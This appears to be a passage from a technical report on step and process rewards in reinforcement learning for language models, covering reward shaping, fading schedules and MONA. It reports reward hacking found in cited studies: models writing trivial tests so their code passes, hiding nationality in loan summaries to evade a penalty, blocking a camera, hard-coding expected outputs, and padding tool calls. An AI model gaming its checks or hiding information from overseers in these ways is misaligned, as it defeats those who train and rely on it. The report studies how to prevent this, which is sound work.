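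Adding a potential does not introduce a new bias if the critic has already learned the shaped values, because it then predicts V − Φ and Φ cancels within each δ. A critic that still predicts V is too high by Φ, so until it learns the shaped values, the model gets extra credit for reaching states with high potential.

How training handles responses that hit the length limit also matters. Shen and colleagues explain that training software sets the final value to zero when a run truly ends, but uses the critic's estimate when a run is cut off. If a response that hits the limit counts as wrong, using the critic's estimate would reward the model for stopping in a promising position. Grześ's rule for step limits also requires a final value of zero in this case.

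### Credit for one step at a time

Many methods credit each step only with its own process reward. If that reward is the exact change in the current policy's chance of success, it equals the step's advantage, and the expected update follows the gradient of the outcome objective. With other potentials, the guarantee of preserving the optimal policy no longer holds, because the later reward that would cancel an error is credited to a different step.

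Suppose a model succeeds 70 per cent of the time with method 1 and 60 per cent with method 2, but these rates are estimated as 0.7 and 0.9. With full credit for later rewards, the overestimate of method 2 cancels by the end of the response. With one-step credit, choosing method 2 is credited with the full 0.9. If the choice also receives the outcome reward, and the step reward has weight α, method 1 earns 0.7 + 0.7α on average and method 2 earns 0.6 + 0.9α, so training favours the worse method whenever α is above 0.5. The same problem can arise without any estimation error, if 0.7 and 0.9 are the true success rates of a separate prover. The proof that any prover preserves the optimum relies on total rewards, so it does not cover one-step credit.

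Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested one-step credit with nearly the right potential. They cut each response at five points and sampled four continuations from each cut with the model being trained. Each segment's credit was the change in the share of correct continuations. After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with this credit than with the outcome reward alone. But the continuations made up 91 per cent of generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, outcome-only training could make 584 updates instead of 50, and the resulting model was 14.3 points more accurate than the one trained with step-level credit. With equal training time, the outcome-only model was 7.8 points more accurate.

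They also found that accuracy can fall even when the update points in a good direction. In a separate experiment, they shifted the step credits to average zero within each response and gave them a weight of 5. Accuracy ended 12.4 points below that of outcome-only training. While accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent, the update still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient. Measured by KL divergence, the policy had moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as in runs with a low weight. Singh and colleagues suggest that training over-optimised the step reward.

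### A process reward model that changes

Retraining the PRM between updates is harmless if the total is the same for all responses, each update uses a single version of the PRM, and each step gets credit for all later rewards. The potential then acts as a different baseline in each update. If the total varies between responses, each retraining changes the objective, so the run as a whole no longer maximises any fixed reward.

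Retraining the PRM is riskier with a critic. If the new PRM raises the potential of a prefix by 0.2, the correct shaped value falls by 0.2, and the critic overestimates that prefix until it adjusts. With λ below 1, this error affects the updates. According to Bahrpeyma, the relationship between a shaping signal's rate of change and the learner's stability is an unresolved problem.

### Fading out the step reward

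A trainer can also accept that a step reward changes the objective and remove it before training ends. Behboudian and colleagues took this approach with policy-invariant explicit shaping, which never adds the advice to the reward. The learner keeps one table of values, Q, for the task reward and another, Φ, for the negated advice. It chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on only Q matters, and Q has been estimating the task reward all along.

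On the 2-by-2 grid where the 2015 method had failed, this learner found the shortest route even with advice that pointed away from the goal. With good advice, it learned faster than one without advice on the 20-by-20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. On the small grid, C = 5 worked best for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice, so choosing the right schedule requires some idea of how good the advice is.

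In a language model trained by policy gradient, the step rewards change the same weights as the outcome reward, and there is no separate table for the task reward. Fading out the step rewards stops them from changing the weights further but does not undo the changes they have already made.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared a fixed and a fading weight in training Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The model selects shots, orders them, trims them, or adds sound and transitions (called Fine Cut). One language model scored every turn as −1, 0 or 1, and a different one helped to grade the finished edits. Zhao et al. standardised the turn scores separately at each turn number and credited each turn only with its own score and the outcome.

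With a fixed weight of 0.5, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often reached a limit before delivering a result. The scoring rules probably contributed. A turn that found relevant new information could earn 1, while routine file operations earned 0, and writing a valid file was not enough to earn credit. A turn spent looking at more footage could therefore score higher than one spent finishing the task.

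For the second version, they took the same run at update 20 and lowered the weight to zero by update 30. Training then continued on the outcome reward alone until update 50. The table shows results on 81 tasks from films not used in training:

| Training reward | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns | Tool calls | Runs stopped by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
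| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Fading process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

Fading reversed the decline and gave the best overall score. Most of its gain over outcome-only training came from one kind of task, Fine Cut. On the other three kinds, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 0.568 and 0.559. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the rise in unfinished runs from 0.3 to 44.1 per cent is too large to be.

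### What fading leaves behind

Once the weight is zero, the updates follow the outcome objective again, but they start from the policy that the step rewards produced. After 20 such updates, the video model still made almost twice as many tool calls as the model trained on outcomes alone. Some of this persistence is useful, because the model would have lost its gain on Fine Cut if it had returned to the behaviour that outcome training alone produces.

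Undesirable behaviour can persist for the same reason. Suppose step rewards have led a model to give the padded response B 81.5 per cent of the time and the concise response A 18.5 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example with a KL penalty. After the step rewards fade out, both responses earn an outcome reward of 1, so the reward does not push the model back towards A. A KL penalty towards the original reference model does, because the penalised objective has a single optimum, where the model gives A 71.4 per cent of the time, but training must continue long enough to reach it. If the reference is updated along with the model, the padding can remain. If the step rewards have made correct answers very rare, most groups contain none, and the restored objective provides almost no signal.

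The timing of the fade therefore matters, but experiments have not produced a general rule. *MaxIM* (2026), which trains models to update a summary as new text arrives, tested several schedules on scientific papers. Accuracy was 54.4 per cent with the task reward alone, 57.1 per cent with a constant shaping weight, and 66.4 per cent when the weight faded between 45 and 60 per cent of the way through training. Fading it from 13 to 60 per cent or from 65 to 90 per cent gave an accuracy of about 61 per cent. These schedules also differ in how long the fade lasts, so the results do not isolate the effect of timing. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025), which trains models to answer questions with retrieved documents, a linear fade did worse than fixed weights, apparently because the extra rewards shrank too early. Zhao and colleagues chose their window after seeing where the run with a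 fixed weight went wrong.

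## Step rewards that are meant to change the optimum

This report has so far judged step rewards against the outcome-optimal policies, but such a policy can reach right answers through bad reasoning or give wrong answers that pass a faulty check. A step reward that preserves the optimum also preserves these faults, so some trainers choose step rewards that change the optimum.

### What an invariant reward cannot prefer

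A new response to the ticket question, X, misreads "10 euros off the total" as "10 euros each", multiplies by five and answers 50. The answer is right, so X earns an outcome reward of 1, as A does.

If step rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged for every outcome reward, all complete responses have the same total step reward c. Therefore

[R(A) + B(A)] − [R(X) + B(X)] = (1 + c) − (1 + c) = 0,

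and the reward gives no reason to prefer A. Under the strict reading of invariance, this is true even for a single known outcome reward, because A and X must both stay optimal. With a KL penalty, A and X keep the proportion they have in the reference model.

Step rewards based on the chance of success can even reward the misreading. In the earlier example, A's first step raised that chance from 70 to 95 per cent. A model that writes "each ticket costs 10 euros" only has to multiply by five, so its chance of answering 50 may rise just as much. If it does, the false statement receives the same reward of 0.25.

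The same algebra applies to answers that pass the checker without solving the problem. A program that passes its tests only because it contains a list of the expected outputs earns 1, the same as a working program, while an honest attempt that fails the tests earns 0. Adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves the differences between them unchanged.

### How common flawed but correct solutions are

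*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that outcome-trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer to olympiad problems 80.1 per cent of the time but reasoned correctly only 39.7 per cent. If every sound solution also had the right answer, about half of the right answers came from flawed reasoning.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model into six types. In one type, the model assumes something convenient that happens to be true, for example that a triangle is equilateral. In another, which they call a miracle step, the right result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. To see where these results came from, they made the model answer without reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle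 steps and 63 per cent of those with other flaws. They think memorised answers are probably part of the explanation.

Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly, but never with sound reasoning. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 came from flawed reasoning. The rates are probably lower on problems not selected this way.

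Training with an outcome reward does not remove flawed reasoning from correct solutions. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40 per cent of three models' correct solutions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed at about 30 per cent.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a solution only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that outcome training improves this measure too. This is compatible with the previous finding, although the two seem to conflict. If accuracy rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and 30 per cent of right answers have flawed reasoning both before and after training, then right answers with sound reasoning rise from 28 to 42 per cent of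 all responses and those with flawed reasoning from 12 to 18 per cent. Outcome training reinforces sound reasoning where it makes a right answer more likely, but gives it no advantage over flawed reasoning that is just as likely to produce one.

Models can also write reasoning that they don't use. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points, made it answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. They also gave the reasoning to a second model, with and without the question, and tested whether it reached the same answer. Training Qwen2.5-3B on outcome rewards reduced the reasoning's influence on the answer in 19 of 40 tasks and made the reasoning less sufficient on its own in 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model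 trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

### The original argument for process supervision

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first broad comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on simple word problems, and human raters checked the reasoning behind its right answers. In one example, the model reached the correct number of face masks by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day".

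The table gives error rates in per cent. In each case a reward model also helped to choose among 96 sampled solutions.

| Training method | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation of human solutions | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation, then final answers | 14.2 | 3.7 |
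| Imitation, then a PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The 12.4 figure comes from a model that had seen only five worked solutions. Models that first learned to imitate human reasoning did much better, and for them a PRM reduced flawed reasoning no more than feedback on final answers did. The raters also disagreed a lot. The figure would be 2.1 if it counted only the errors both raters saw, and 22.8 if it counted every error either saw. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for showing a model good reasoning than for using step rewards.

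Uesato and colleagues also argued for step rewards on grounds that apply beyond mathematics. People can approve a step only if they understand it, so their feedback selects for understandable reasoning. An assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction could gain by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Rating each action by itself removes this incentive to tamper, because later changes in the user's preferences don't add to the reward. Uesato and colleagues expected the difference between step and outcome rewards to be smaller in mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer, than in settings where manipulation can improve the measured outcome.

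*Let's Verify Step by Step* argued that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but the paper reported a negative alignment tax because its process reward model (PRM) was also better at picking correct solutions. The PRM picked a correct solution for 72.9 per cent of 234 problems from recent exams, against 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on outcomes. But the experiment used PRMs only to choose among finished solutions, so it could not reveal that models trained on PRM scores can learn to inflate them, as later happened.

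### Training that penalises flawed reasoning

Ding and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. A second model, trained to locate errors, classifies the reasoning behind correct answers as sound or flawed. Flawed reasoning lowers the reward for a correct answer by 1, which is half the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. This penalty applies once per response, regardless of the number of steps.

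Under GRPO, this reward's effect on flawed solutions changes as the model improves. Let s be the share of sound correct solutions in a group and u the share of wrong ones. The average reward is s − u, so a flawed solution, which earns 0, has an advantage proportional to u − s. Training encourages flawed solutions while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions and discourages them afterwards. Ding and colleagues intended this change because flawed solutions had helped the model learn quickly at first.

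In experiments, the new reward lowered the share of flawed solutions and raised accuracy on competition mathematics and science questions at nearly every checkpoint. Responses did not get longer, and training took less than 20 per cent more time. An alternative that rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error worked less well. With that reward, the model wrote only the steps it was confident about, which left the kind of gaps in reasoning that the reward was supposed to remove.

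Mang and colleagues score the whole solution against a rubric written for the specific problem. They tested models on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with 1,024 attempts at each. After training on outcomes, at least one attempt was both correct and sound for 26.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 62.6 per cent after training with the rubric reward. The rubric reward also made miracle steps 71 per cent less common and raised the share of problems with at least one right answer, sound or not, from about 58 to 84 per cent.

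Yu and colleagues added their measures of the reasoning to the outcome reward. Both measures improved, and accuracy stayed at the level of outcome-only training. A model could raise the sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when they removed paraphrases of the question. At their preferred weight, the sufficiency bonus was as large as the reward for a correct answer. A wrong answer with self-sufficient reasoning therefore earned the same reward as a right answer without it, though with no visible harm to accuracy.

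### MONA and the overseer's approval

A different way of changing the optimum is to limit which rewards count towards an action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the learner maximises

r(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps do not count towards the action.

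Farquhar and colleagues deliberately accept the drawbacks of one-step credit because later rewards can also reinforce plans that the overseer would reject. They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a high but undeserved later reward.

Suppose a model writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. The tests can be thorough or trivial, but both kinds are equally valid and earn 0.1. The code earns the fraction of tests it passes, which is 0.6 for the thorough tests and 1 for the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 if the tests are thorough and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 if they are trivial. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases, so the model has no reason to make the tests trivial.

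MONA's optimal policy depends on the overseer's approval. If the approval is the expected future reward under some policy μ, the learner chooses the action with the highest Q^μ(s, a). Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal for the original reward if μ is optimal, and otherwise at least as good as μ. MONA thus improves on the overseer's plan one step at a time, whereas ordinary training searches for the best plan, even one nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA learner has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the current action look good to the overseer.

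They compared the two methods in three settings, with the same rewards for both:

- Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code. Ordinary training produced trivial tests, a high measured reward and poor results on hidden tests. MONA had a lower measured reward and better code.
- The same model summarised loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the summaries conveyed nationality through their tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without this information.
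- A learner on a grid had to push one box into a hole. With a long planning horizon, it blocked a camera and pushed in two. With MONA's horizon of one step, it did not.

The source of the approval matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The hidden signals came back because that copy also reacted to the tone of the summaries. The overseer therefore has to approve steps based on whether they look useful in advance, without testing how they turn out.

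MONA's drawback is that it cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played and experts first took for a mistake. MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that lists the expected test outputs. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time.

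Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in the grid task with learned approval. In the data released with the original paper, ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of runs, while MONA never did and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. With the best learned approval, the learner still never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs. Heath trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so the low figure may be due more to short training than to learned approval.

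### Writing the preference into the objective

MONA spreads the trainer's preferences over many separate approvals, and nobody can directly see how much they reduce accuracy. One reply is that any preference beyond the outcome should go in an explicit objective, R(y) + B(y), where B(y) represents what the trainer wants besides a right answer. Potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of zero can still be used to speed up learning, because it also preserves the optimum of this new objective.

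However, stating a preference explicitly in the reward doesn't make it enforceable. The loan reward explicitly penalized mentioning nationality, but the model trained in the ordinary way avoided the penalty and still passed the information on. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that when rewards are combined, even a policy that balances them as well as possible can be a bad one, because the algorithm has no access to the trainer's true goal. An explicit bonus suits mathematical solutions that a judge can read in full, while MONA addresses long tasks in which the judge may miss how the steps work together.

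A trainer who does write down a preference can limit what it costs. Suppose B(y) always lies between 0 and b. Let π° be the most accurate policy and π′ the best policy for R + B. Then

E_π′[R] + b ≥ E_π′[R + B] ≥ E_π°[R + B] ≥ E_π°[R],

so the bonus lowers accuracy by at most b, even if the judge that awards it is often wrong. If b is below 1 and the model can answer correctly with certainty, accuracy doesn't fall at all.

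The bonus should also not depend on the number of steps. A single judgement of the whole text meets this requirement, while a sum or average over steps invites padding or splitting. For the ticket question, a judge could award 0.2 for sound and concise reasoning, 0.1 for sound but repetitive reasoning and 0 for flawed reasoning. Assume that the judge, like the PRM, misses the misreading in C:

| Response | Outcome reward | Bonus | Total |
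|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B, correct and padded | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| X, correct through a misreading | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, wrong | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A is now the only optimal response, and the judge's mistake about C does no harm. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1 and the earlier reference model, which produces only A, B and C, A's share rises from 71.4 to 87.2 per cent and B's share falls from 28.6 to 12.8 per cent. C stays at about 0.002 per cent.

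The size of the bonus also determines how much accuracy the trainer will give up for a sound and concise method. A flawed method that always finds the right answer earns a reward of 1. A sound and concise method earns 1.2 times its success rate if its failures get no bonus, so the trainer prefers it as long as it succeeds more than 83 per cent of the time. A trainer who wants to give up less accuracy can lower the bonus.

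*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) defines such an objective for chart questions. The model has to state the chart type, reconstruct the data table and show its calculation, and each part earns a weighted reward. The calculation reward averages over a fixed number of early steps and scores the rest as a whole, so extra steps don't add to it. But the process rewards aren't limited to less than the difference in outcome reward between a right and a wrong answer. If all the weights were 1, the chart type and table alone could add 3, while a correct answer adds 1, so a wrong answer with a perfect table could score higher than a right answer with a bad table.

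Ordinary GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can turn a tiny difference in the bonus into a full-sized training signal, as it did in the ScalePRM experiments. Sinha and colleagues divide only when the standard deviation is above 1, so small differences stay small.

A bonus smaller than the outcome gap can't fix every fault. The program that lists its expected outputs still earns 1, while an honest program that fails its tests earns at most 0.2. An honest program that works earns 1.2, so cheating remains the best policy only if the model can't write one. In that case, the trainer needs a penalty at least as large as the outcome gap, or a better outcome check that gives cheating programs no reward.

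Formal proofs already have such a check. In the setting that Kim and Yun studied, Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the outcome reward covers the reasoning too. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) pursues the same goal for proofs in ordinary language. It trains a verifier to find errors, uses a further check to reduce the number of errors the verifier invents, and rewards the model for the quality of the whole proof. But a stricter check can slow learning at first. When Ding and colleagues first tried treating solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning as wrong, the model started more slowly than with the plain outcome reward, though it ended up more accurate.
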